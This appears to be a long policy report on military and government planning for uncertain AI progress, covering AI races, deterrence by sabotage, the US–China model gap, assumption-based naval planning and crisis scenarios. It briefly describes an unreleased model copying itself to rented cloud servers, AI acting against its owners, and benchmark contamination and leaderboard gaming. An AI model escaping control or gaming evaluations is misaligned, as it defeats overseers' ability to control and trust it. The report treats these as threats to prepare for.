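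### Whether a small lead could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) and *AI 2027* explore how rapid progress could turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage. The usual mechanism is AI that speeds up AI research. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and research goes ten times faster once AI does most of it. By the time the rival reaches that point, still six months behind, the leader will have made five years' worth of progress at the old pace.

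The value of a lead depends on the size of the speed-up. At the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred for Anthropic in November 2026, a six-month lead would be worth about ten months of ordinary progress. That is useful but hardly decisive, although the factor could rise.

The leader would also have to turn better models into military power before its rival could copy them or respond. Drexler points out that systems that do well in controlled conditions often fail against an adversary, and that tanks, strategic bombing and small drones all performed unexpectedly in war. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* suggests that being first may not be decisive as frontier models become more accessible. A small lead looks most dangerous in cyber attack, because software doesn't have to be manufactured, and least dangerous where an advantage depends on building and testing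 equipment.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

If a decisive lead is possible, rivals have a reason to prevent it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets close. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that expected sabotage would hold back, so in theory nobody would need to carry out the threat. Their strategy also includes efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to stay competitive.

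The theory requires the weaker state to believe that it faces disaster if it waits, to see how close its rival is, and to have a way of stopping the project without starting a wider war. On the first condition, IAPS says China would have to expect near-total loss of power if only the United States developed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A government that believed in gradual progress would not have this fear. Seeing how close a rival is becomes difficult if important work can take place in a small data centre.

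The threat is also more tempting to carry out if the attacker would lose little through sabotage. If a cyber attack on a data centre always worked and meant a loss of 15 for the weaker country in the table above, it would look better than waiting whenever p exceeded about 6%. States might then routinely sabotage one another over suspicions too weak to justify a war. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the competition as a series of games and found that mutual sabotage could be a stable outcome. Adding "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes made the situation less stable, while shared risks such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

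A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. It argues that nuclear deterrence rests on a stalemate, whereas a huge advantage for the first to build AGI would turn the contest into a sprint. Each side would be tempted to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the other could. Under the sabotage theory, the risk of becoming a target would counter this temptation, but only if a rival could notice the sprint in time.

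Other critics object to any reliance on threats of attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) regard an all-out race, driven by the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage, as a serious danger in itself. They propose making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces.

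Resilience conflicts with *Superintelligence Strategy* because deterrence by sabotage works only while each side's AI projects remain vulnerable, and resilience removes that vulnerability. In the payoff table, resilience makes an attack less attractive, but it also leaves a leader freer to race ahead. It is the safer choice if progress is gradual, but if progress is abrupt, it would probably need to come with some assurance about how the leader intends to use its advantage.

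### Why confidence in winning is dangerous

Drexler argues that no state can have justified confidence that it will win an AI race, because it can't predict the course of research, its rival's secret progress or the result of a war in which both sides use AI. He also argues that a state that did gain such confidence would be in greater danger. If its rival reached the same conclusion, the rival might consider extreme measures, including nuclear ones. Drexler mentions a high-altitude nuclear explosion, whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy unprotected data centres for hundreds of kilometres without directly killing anyone. A government might gamble that the retaliation would be similarly limited.

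*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* calls it unrealistic for governments to stop competing now and recommends preparing plans for a late change of course. These plans would include ways to verify what weapons each side has without exposing sensitive details, and the mass deployment of defensive systems. AI might make both easier.

The second part of the argument is persuasive and fits the payoff table, where the weaker country prefers to attack once it puts the probability of the abrupt case above one-third, well before it is sure of losing. Signs that the leader was about to win could push the weaker country's estimate past that point. The first part supports caution less firmly than Drexler suggests, because leaders often gamble without being confident, and uncertainty can lead a country to strike as well as to negotiate. His remedy also depends on inspection methods that nobody has yet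 demonstrated at this scale, and a rival might refuse them for fear of revealing its weaknesses. Preparing the plans still costs little compared with a race, and it commits neither side to anything.

### From advanced AI to national power

All these arguments assume that advanced AI gives its owner power over other states. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, examined how that might happen. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026, he sets out five mechanisms through which AGI could raise or lower the power of the United States or China:

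- growth and production
- influence over information
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control, where the AI pursues aims its owners did not intend
- the political effects that follow from the rest

AGI does not automatically lead to dominance under any of them. The last two could easily weaken the country that develops AGI first, for example if its systems acted against it or mass unemployment brought down its government. A planner who counts only military capabilities would miss this and overestimate what a rival gains from being first.

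People who think that power comes from spreading a technology through the economy care most about growth and production. Their view usually implies the gradual case, but a gradual lead can still become permanent. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" describes a loop in which a country deploys AI widely, earns more from it and reinvests the proceeds, so its lead keeps growing. If two equal economies grew at 5% and 3% a year, the first would be 47% larger after 20 years. The weaker country would fall behind by only about 2% in any one year, so there would never be an obvious moment for it to attack. It might respond instead with trade barriers, espionage or subsidies, and a defence plan should allow for all three.

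### The gap between American and Chinese models

How far one country leads should be easier to establish than what the lead is worth, but estimates from 2026 disagree widely. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But two months later, Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (2026) reported a much larger gap on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% less.

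Artificial Analysis had changed the test in between. In late October it added real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that developers cannot see in advance. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. American companies also released stronger models in November, so the revision may not explain the whole difference. Scores near a test's maximum also understate the gaps between models. A model that gets 94% of questions right makes twice as many mistakes as one that gets 97%.

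Measuring the gap in months gives another answer. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public American models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The best open-weight models are Chinese. The same gap in points can represent different lengths of time, depending on how quickly the leaders are improving. An 18-point gap is three months of progress if they gain six points a month, but nine months if they gain two.

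All these figures cover released models, so they leave out any that companies and governments keep private. They also measure only one kind of competition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* notes that limited resources and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other measures as well. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones, any of which might produce the next surprise.

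American controls on the sale of AI chips make the future gap harder to predict, partly because the policy keeps changing. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, a decision that analysts cited in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) consider a threat to a key American advantage. Then a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Such centres had let Chinese developers use chips they could not import. The United States is also trying to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that these pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

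The controls could also have the opposite effect in the long run, because a shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a reason to write more efficient software and build their own hardware. In June, Bloomberg Intelligence credited a leaner approach for the narrowing gap. The net effect depends on how quickly China replaces what it can't buy and on future decisions in Washington, which Beijing can't predict either.

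The disagreement matters less than it seems for most military planning. The worked estimate for putting AI to use in one army division ran from 21 months to more than eleven years, so a single delay in training or testing could cancel out a lead of three to nine months in models. A planner buying equipment should assume that a Chinese opponent will have models of roughly similar quality. The exact gap becomes important in the abrupt case, when a few months might decide who crosses a threshold first. Public rankings are a poor guide to the gap in that case, because the decisive model would probably be secret.

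### How forecasts can bring about a race

A forecast of an AI race can help to cause one. Suppose two governments would each spend $10 billion a year on military AI if they had no rival, and each adds 50 cents for every dollar it expects the other to spend. Spending settles at $20 billion each (10 + 0.5 × 20). Now suppose both governments come to believe forecasts of a decisive advantage and add 80 cents instead. Spending settles at $50 billion each (10 + 0.8 × 50), although the technology hasn't changed. An analyst who predicted $50 billion at the start would have been wrong at the time but would seem to have been right a few years later. If each side matched the other dollar for dollar, spending would keep rising until something else stopped it.

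There is some evidence that this has happened. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. In 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, later a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned of China's progress and called for tighter chip controls and a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how a general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became a concern about China in the same period. AI companies have made similar arguments. Anthropic argues in a paper with two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up, a policy that would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

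None of this proves that forecasts caused the race. China published its national AI plan in 2017, four years before the commission reported, and companies in both countries would have competed for customers anyway. The essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend. It argues that whether China races or holds back will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of progress and the difficulty of catching up, and that American decisions, especially on chips, affect both.

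Import AI asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how much powerful AI could change the world, which may make them readier to attack, or to say little and hope for stability. Saying little is a poor option, because a government that learns of the abrupt case late has less time to negotiate or protect itself, and its rival may already believe in it.

A better approach is to use conditional forecasts, which Sarma and colleagues recommend and which estimate how events would develop under different investments or diplomatic choices. A ministry could ask how the date when China reaches AGI would change if the United States tightened chip controls, relaxed them or offered an agreement. The answers would still be uncertain, but they would reflect that the rival's behaviour is partly a response to the ministry's own. The ministry can then ask what a rival who expects abrupt progress would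 conclude from each of its plans. A public promise to achieve dominance through AI would give that rival a reason to act early, even if the programme behind it were small.

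## Finding the assumptions that AI could break, and watching them

A ministry that cannot predict AI can still find out which of its plans depend on a particular prediction. Assumption-based planning is a method for doing this. It starts with an existing plan and has five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions.
2. Find those that are load-bearing, meaning that the plan would have to change if they were false, and that could fail within the plan's life.
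3. Set signposts, which are events or measurements that show such an assumption is failing.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which help the force cope if it fails anyway.

### Origin and record

RAND developed the method for the US Army as the Cold War ended, and *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets it out in full. An Army exercise called Army 21 looked at doctrine up to 30 years ahead, mainly by extending current trends. Trends are a poor guide in very uncertain times, so RAND's team started from what the Army already believed.

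The team found 23 assumptions in a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of them unstated. To find out what might break these assumptions, the team asked 16 experts at RAND, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine waking up after 30 years asleep. Each expert had to guess what the Army now did, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions showed which changes they thought would matter most.

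Dewar's 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, lists users of the method in the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, at least two foreign armed forces, and several companies and universities. In a case Dewar dates to 1987, the method exposed an unstated belief that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, and the Army changed its draft doctrine to stress keeping it. The lead lasted, so the case is good evidence that the method finds hidden assumptions but weak evidence that it prevents disasters. In late 2000 the method also revealed that a manufacturer was counting on continued economic growth, but the market fell before the company had properly considered a downturn.

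Both stories come from a developer of the method. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that even following a plan for years would prove little without a competing plan to compare it with. They judged the method by whether planners found it useful, which is a much weaker test.

The method also needs a plan made within a budget, because planners reveal their assumptions when they have to give something up. RAND's team once tried it on an Army list of desired equipment that ignored cost, and learned very little because the list covered almost anything that might happen.

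### The assumptions behind a surface fleet

Suppose a navy plans to keep large crewed surface ships as the core of its fleet until 2050. The US Navy has a similar plan. It wants 15 nuclear-powered battleships by 2055 and 47 medium uncrewed vessels by 2031, according to Defense One's *Drone boats make debut in Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan* (2026). Each battleship would cost $17.5 billion to $22 billion, according to Lundquist's *For the U.S. Navy, Biggest isn't always Best* (2026). Bryan Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Defense One that such a ship would normally take five years to design and at least seven to build. If the navy in the example began designing its ship in 2028, it would receive the first one in 2040 at the earliest, ten years before the plan ends.

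To list the assumptions, planners take each choice in the plan and ask what must be true for it to make sense. The American plan calls the battleship a "robust, survivable forward command and control platform". That is true only if enemies cannot find the ship or cannot hit it, and its networks keep working near the enemy. Planners would learn much less from a promise to recruit excellent crews, because every navy would want them.

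Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might be better than insiders at imagining what could change. Rivals sometimes do this work unasked. Sisk (2026) reported in *China calls Trump battleship ‘easier target’ amid mixed US reception* that China had called the American battleship an "easier target". An opinion essay by Goldstein (2026), *Chinese military analysts can’t wait for the US Navy’s battleship era*, discusses a Chinese military assessment of the ship's weaknesses. Rivals have reasons to exaggerate, so planners should treat such criticism as a list of things to check.

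Many assumptions drop out at the second step. The navy may assume that it will fight alongside allies, but it might want the same ships if it had to fight alone, so that belief is not load-bearing. It also assumes that most heavy goods will still travel by sea in 2050. The plan does rest on that, but AI is very unlikely to make it false by then. At least four assumptions remain:

- Ships can avoid being found for long enough to fight.
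- Defending a ship costs less than attacking it.
- Uncrewed vessels cannot do the work of crewed ships.
- Ships' networks can withstand cyber attack.

AI could break the first assumption by helping an enemy update a ship's position more often. At 30 knots, a ship last seen an hour ago could be anywhere within 30 nautical miles, an area of about 2,800 square nautical miles. After ten minutes, the area is about 79 square nautical miles, which a missile can search much more easily. Software that combines satellite images, radar and radio signals could shorten the gap between sightings. The use of AI against Iran is limited evidence for this, because following a moving ship is a different problem from finding a target on land. Eric Lies, in an essay in CIMSEC's *Force Structure* section, argues that fleets "have never been more visible". But Burdette and colleagues expect AI to help those who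 hide as well, so this assumption could survive.

To test the assumption about cost, planners need to word it more exactly, as the assumption that a ship can defeat the largest attack an enemy could afford to launch at once. Suppose a ship carries 120 interceptors at $2 million each and fires two at every attacking drone, and each drone costs $50,000. The ship can stop 60 drones for $240 million, while the enemy spends $3 million. That is worth spending to save a $20 billion ship, but the ship then has no interceptors left. The American plan expects lasers and electronic warfare to reduce the need for expensive munitions. A laser shot costs very little, but if the laser needs five seconds per drone and the drones are in range for a minute, it stops only 12. The ship can therefore defeat at most 72 drones that arrive together, however cheap each shot is. AI could help an enemy guide more drones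 than that and time their arrival.

The case for replacing crewed ships with uncrewed ones depends partly on communications. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor or no connectivity. Poor connectivity favours crewed ships as long as uncrewed ones need remote control, but it would favour uncrewed ships if AI on board could act alone. Uncrewed ships' engines would also have to run for weeks without a mechanic, and a better AI model would not repair them if they broke down.

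Cyber defence is vulnerable because AI agents could ease the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes, which might let an enemy attack many ships' systems at once.

### Choosing signposts and actions

Analysts commonly show a minister a list of assumptions, get the minister's agreement and then present the results. Paul Davis of RAND considers this inadequate, even when the minister finds every assumption reasonable. He wants the analysis to include ways to hedge against the assumptions failing, which he thinks are worth more than the last refinements to a plan for the expected future. The signposts and actions below provide such hedges for the fleet. The trigger values, which are the signpost values at which a stated action or review begins, are invented.

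| Assumption | Signpost and trigger | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships can avoid being found | In exercises, the opposing team's latest position for a hiding ship stays less than 10 minutes old for a whole day | Buy decoys and practise sailing with radars and radios off | Buy longer-range missiles, so that ships can fight from further away |
| Defence costs less than attack | Any country sends 36 coordinated drones at one target, half the number the ship can stop | Develop faster lasers and cheaper interceptors | Put missile launchers in containers that small vessels or lorries can carry |
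| Uncrewed vessels cannot replace crewed ships | An uncrewed vessel works for 60 days without repairs or a radio link | Give crewed ships jobs that need people, such as repairing other vessels at sea | Train officers to command uncrewed groups |
| Networks can withstand cyber attack | In an authorised test, AI agents take control of a ship's engines or weapons without expert help | Use AI to find and repair flaws in the ship's software | Practise sailing and fighting with the networks off |

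Dewar explains the difference between shaping and hedging with the example of a dinner date and an unreliable car. Repairing the car is shaping, and asking a neighbour in advance to borrow theirs is hedging. Hedges are harder to think of because planners have to imagine that the assumption has already failed, work out what navy they would then want, and pick out the parts they would have to start now.

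The failure of an assumption can be good news. Uncrewed vessels that could do the work of crewed ships might save money and lives. Dewar and colleagues also count steps to bring about a welcome failure as shaping. Here, the navy might prefer to take such steps by investing in autonomy. It could instead protect the assumption by underfunding its uncrewed programme, but that would not stop a rival from building such vessels.

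A hedge can also weaken a shaping action. Dewar and colleagues compare this to meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, but it may invite the attack. Similarly, a navy that publicly bought replacements for its large ships might persuade a rival that the large ships were vulnerable and worth spending money to attack. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such hedges secret or delaying them until the shaping actions are clearly failing. A democracy would struggle to keep a shipbuilding programme secret, and delay works only if there is enough warning.

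The method's biggest weakness for AI is that it treats assumptions one at a time. Four assumptions can fail in 15 combinations (2⁴ − 1), and ten in 1,023, so Dewar and colleagues advise planners to study a combination only when it clearly needs special attention. AI is a good reason to make that exception, because one advance could break several assumptions together. Suppose a navy bought more interceptors in case its ships could be found, and more decoys in case defending them became too expensive. Each hedge would rely on the other assumption, so both would fail if an enemy could find and overwhelm the ships. Missile launchers in containers would still be useful, because the navy could spread them among many small vessels. The American plan contains a similar tension. Seapower's *FY 2027 shipbuilding plan provides stark assessment but questions remain* raises the question of how a battleship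 that concentrates so much capability in one vessel fits with the US Navy's "hedge strategy" of spreading it out.

### What makes a signpost usable

People who disagree about the plan should be able to agree on whether a signpost has appeared. One of RAND's Army 21 groups studied a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. The group looked hard for a single event that would show this was happening and found none. Even UN intervention in the next seven conflicts would not have settled the question. "AI makes ships visible" is similarly hard to settle. The age of a ship's last known position is a better signpost because two umpires can check it.

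The signpost must also appear early enough for the navy to respond. Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, whether there will be warning, and how long the response would take. An action can wait if the warning would come early enough or, without warning, if the navy could complete it quickly after the assumption failed. All other actions are candidates for starting now.

For the example navy, a new class of large ship takes 12 years, plus perhaps two to decide on it and fund it. If ships became easy to find in 2045, the signpost would have to reach its trigger by 2031. If they became easy to find in 2035, the navy would have needed the warning in 2021, so it can't wait for a signpost before designing an alternative. If containers of missiles took three years in all, a warning in 2032 would still be early enough for the 2035 case.

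The same arithmetic can show that a signpost suits one action but not another. Suppose the largest coordinated drone attack doubles in size every three years. The trigger of 36 drones then gives three years' warning before attacks reach 72, which is just enough time to buy the containers. An action that needs 14 years' warning would require a trigger of about three drones (72 ÷ 2^(14/3)), and the navy could learn almost nothing about future attacks from one that small.

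Anyone with a stake in the plan may try to influence the measurement. A rival could stage a demonstration to frighten the navy or hide a real capability to reassure it. Inside the navy, an admiral who commands large ships could stop the opposing team in an exercise from using its best software. A signpost is harder to manipulate if several people measure it separately and the rules of the test are fixed beforehand.

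Someone also has to be responsible for watching each signpost. Dewar and colleagues note that the planners may be the wrong people to watch every one, and that intelligence or technology specialists are often better placed. For the fleet, the intelligence service could count drones in foreign exercises, and an independent test office could run the cyber trials. Each should report on a set date to an official who doesn't depend on the shipbuilding budget.

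### RAND's indicators of AI progress

Measurements of ships and drones may come too late for a decision with a 14-year lead time. Broader signs of AI progress could give earlier warning. Sarma and colleagues propose five indicators, each tied to a question that divides forecasters or worries security officials.

| Indicator | What to monitor | What it could help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Results on reasoning tests that memorised answers cannot solve | Whether current methods are enough to reach AGI |
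| Automation of AI research | The share of research tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will greatly speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity among workers of different skill, depth of adoption, and national statistics | How far use lags behind capability |
| Investment in compute | The cost of training runs, and whether models keep improving as it rises | Whether spending more brings smaller and smaller gains |
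| Sensitive capabilities | Government tests of cyber, biological and autonomous operations | Whether models can act on what they know |

Only the last indicator bears directly on the fleet, through cyber attack and autonomy. The others would give earlier but much less specific warning. AI might take over most AI research years before anyone used it to track ships better, or the research might go into something else. A navy could use the broad indicators to decide how often to take its own measurements. For example, it could test its ships against an opposing team every year, then every three months once AI did more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues likewise think annual assessments would be too slow if AI with very large effects arrived in the late 2020s.

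They also propose matching the speed of response to the kind of evidence. Security measures should take effect as soon as a model shows a dangerous capability, before it is in wide use, and should be based on the shorter of the plausible timelines. Research and training should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting them is expensive. Help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs, as long as the means to provide it already exist.

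For the fleet, this would mean repairing a ship's software as soon as a model could attack it, even if no enemy was known to have that model. Research on autonomy would continue every year. The navy would shrink its crews only after uncrewed vessels had done the work at sea. These categories overlap, as Sarma and colleagues acknowledge. A single demonstration of an AI that could run a warship would be a reason both to improve defences and to change what the navy buys.

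### Whether triggers should be automatic

Sarma and colleagues warn against treating their indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI has passed professional examinations, reached top scores on tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and spread to consumers very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They think this is partly because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people dispute their importance once they are reached, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They value the indicators mainly as a basis for regular assessment and a shared vocabulary.

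The same history supports the opposite conclusion. Governments may have let those milestones pass because nobody had promised to act on them. A review without a fixed trigger is easy to postpone, particularly when the programme supports shipyards and careers. As Danzig observed, officials who admit uncertainty weaken their claim on the budget, so they have little reason to call for a review.

Sarma and colleagues partly accept this, since elsewhere they recommend clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than 50% of AI research. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what should happen when a trigger is met.

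False alarms are the main reason not to let a trigger cancel a ship automatically. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an assumption has failed, and that its signpost reaches the trigger in 80% of cases where the assumption has failed and 20% of cases where it has not. When the trigger is reached, the chance that the assumption has failed is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so automatic cancellation would be a mistake more than two times in three. If a second signpost with the same error rates also reached its trigger, and its errors were independent of the first's, the chance would rise to 64%. A review is worth holding even at 31%, because it costs very little compared with a $20 billion ship.

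A sensible compromise is to make the review automatic but leave its conclusion open. The navy could set a 90-day deadline and hold back money for the next ship until a named minister explained in writing why the plan should continue. Cheap, reversible steps, such as more frequent cyber tests, could begin automatically. This still depends on the minister reading the review, but postponing the review would at least require a decision that others could see.

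### How signposts fail

Sarma and colleagues report that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A navy that needed 14 years' warning might have to replace its benchmark seven times, and each replacement would give somebody a chance to argue that the old trigger no longer applied. The RAND indicators already have this problem. The table's status column lists models as performing well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but an earlier chapter reports that one model scored about 85% in February 2026. The navy should therefore define its trigger as an ability, such as following a ship for a day, and treat any particular test as a temporary way to measure it.

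High scores can also be misleading. GPT-4 could guess a missing answer option in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen some of the test during training. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Outside testers often get much lower scores than developers report. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent tests with secret or frequently changed questions. A navy could write its own questions from exercise recordings that no developer has seen.

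Outsiders can't see much of the most important progress in AI. AI companies are best placed to measure how much of their research AI does, but they may not want to publish a figure that could help competitors or attract regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on common measures, voluntarily or through an arrangement with government. Otherwise, outsiders have to infer the figure from indirect signs, which is far less reliable.

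Rival states have even more reason for secrecy. A navy that had learned to track its opponent's ships would gain most by keeping this secret until a war. Dewar and colleagues give the anti-tank weapons of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war as an example of this kind of surprise, and conclude that when such a surprise is possible, some hedging should begin immediately. The navy can partly make up for missing intelligence by having a team attack its own ships in exercises, using AI that anyone can buy. If the team can find the ships, the navy should assume that a capable rival could too. The navy learns much less if the team fails, because the rival may have better models, more satellites or a method the team did not think of.

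Signposts also cover only assumptions that somebody has listed. Davis points out that each shock is usually unlikely, but at least one from a long list will probably happen. If 20 independent shocks each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). He therefore recommends general hedges, such as reserve forces and vigorous research, alongside hedges for particular assumptions. For the fleet, this could mean leaving spare space and electrical power in each ship for equipment that nobody has invented yet.

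## Building scenarios and running war games

Assumption-based planning mostly tests a plan one weakness at a time, but a navy could lose both its ability to hide and its ability to stop drones in the same year. Scenarios help planners think about such combinations. A scenario is a description of a possible future, which need not be the most likely one, used to test plans. In a war game, people make decisions inside a scenario and then deal with the results.

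Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to build scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely, because it is plausible and would have very large consequences. A future with very capable AI can warrant preparation for the same reasons, even without agreement on when it will arrive.

### Choosing and crossing the uncertainties

Planners start from a decision, such as whether the navy in the earlier example should keep large crewed ships at the core of its fleet until 2050. They list what they don't know and ask which of these unknowns could change the decision. The price of steel would affect the cost of the fleet but is unlikely to change the decision, because crewed and uncrewed ships both need steel. The speed of AI progress and the speed at which armed forces adopt AI could both change which ships are worth having.

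Each uncertainty then needs at least two clearly different values. Here, fast progress means AI can command a ship for weeks without human help by 2035, and slow progress means models in 2035 are only somewhat better than those of late 2026. Fast adoption means navies take two years to put a new capability into routine use, and slow adoption means they take ten. These adoption times are close to the ends of the range in the worked estimate for an army division.

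Crossing the two uncertainties gives four combinations. Each further yes-or-no question doubles the number, so planners can cross only a few. Some combinations are also incoherent. If planners also asked whether AI will make undersea sensing research ten times faster, two of the eight combinations would pair that acceleration with models that barely improve. Planners can discard those two unless somebody can explain how both could be true. They should keep slow progress with fast adoption, even though it may sound incoherent, because armed forces have not yet made full use of existing models.

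The current plan should do badly in at least one scenario. If the admiral in charge of the shipbuilding programme would happily defend it in all of them, the planners need a harder one. Sarma and colleagues warn against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", and say experience suggests that preparing for harder futures often produces tools that also help in easier ones.

### Four futures for one navy

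If AI progress and adoption are both fast, AI can command a ship in 2035 and navies rely on it by 2037, three years before the first new large ship arrives. The navy would want small orders, software it could replace every few months, and officers who had already practised commanding uncrewed groups. The plan does badly in this scenario because the navy would have spent 12 years and perhaps $20 billion on a ship whose main job cheaper vessels could already do.

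In a scenario where AI progresses fast but navies adopt it slowly, they don't rely on AI commanders until 2045, so crewed ships stay useful for most of the plan's life. The danger comes from attackers, such as a small group of hackers, who can use new AI without going through a navy's testing, doctrine and reorganisation. Better models would do little for the navy, since it can't yet use the ones it has. It would gain more from secure networks, testers and instructors.

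If AI progressed slowly but militaries adopted it quickly, every major force would routinely use it as the United States did against Iran. Opponents would have similar models, so the advantage would go to whichever side trained and organised its forces best and had the most weapons. Drone and missile designs would go out of date slowly, so it would be safer to order long production runs. Large ships would still need their crews, but they would face bigger and better-coordinated attacks.

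The present plan does best if progress and adoption are both slow. In that scenario, crewed ships remain the core of every major fleet. The navy's most likely mistake would be to retire ships early, or let experienced sailors go, to pay for AI units that took ten years to become useful.

All four futures assume that rivals adopt AI at the same speed as the navy. The worst case is probably a fifth, in which progress is fast, a rival adopts AI in two years and the navy takes ten. The rival would then have AI commanders from 2037, eight years before the navy had them in 2045. Planners who considered only the four futures in the grid would overlook this case.

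In his fifth proposition, Danzig accepts that planning for several scenarios is good practice but argues that it will not stop forecasts from failing. He distinguishes prediction, which picks out a particular turn of events, from foresight, which identifies the key variables and a range of alternatives. He expects that foresight, too, will fail repeatedly over decades.

Danzig cites an American military document that looks back over the twentieth century. In 1900, a British strategist would have been watching France, Britain's old enemy. By 1910, Britain and France were allies and the enemy was Germany. By 1920, Britain was in a naval race with the United States and Japan, its allies in the First World War. Scenarios built in 1900 around French shipbuilding and alliances would have been sensible at the time but of little use by 1920.

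Danzig's other example is the detection of biological attacks. When he wrote, detectors looked for a short list of known pathogens, while biotechnology was making it possible to create new ones. A set of scenarios can also leave out what actually happens. A plan that does well in four futures isn't necessarily safe, and the navy still needs equipment it can adapt to a future that nobody described. A single forecast would miss even more, so his objection is no reason to go back to one.

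### From scenarios to capabilities

Governments often leave scenarios unused because nobody works out what the scenarios would require them to do. Capability-based planning addresses this. Planners list the things a government or armed force might have to be able to do, then identify which are needed in many different futures. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of this method in August. The pilot dealt with government responses to AI emergencies rather than weapons purchases, but the method has long been used in defence.

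The team began with four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyber attacks. For each class they chose three questions, each with two possible answers, which gave eight combinations per class and 32 in all. The questions for cyber attacks were whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people had access to the AI, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The final set had 28 or 29 scenarios; the paper gives both figures.

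Fixing the questions in advance makes bias easier to see. The US government once derived a list of capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, so the list was skewed towards terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues accept that another team would have chosen different questions, but their readers can at least see which ones they used.

They then listed 65 capabilities, each a combination of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For every capability and scenario, a rater asks:

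1. Does the scenario create a need for the capability?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help?
5. How much harm would using it cause?

In one of the paper's examples, an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even if officials don't know how likely this is, they can work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power the government would need to make the cloud company shut it down.

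A single rater would have to make 9,100 judgements (65 × 28 × 5) to rate everything. The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and rated each at most twice. They judged that governments would generally need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyber attacks. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government that had prepared 11 of them could still fail.

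The team also tried several rules for setting priorities. Coordination within a government and between countries ranked near the top under almost all of them. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and cutting off AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. If the broader pattern held in a full study, governments could start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept.

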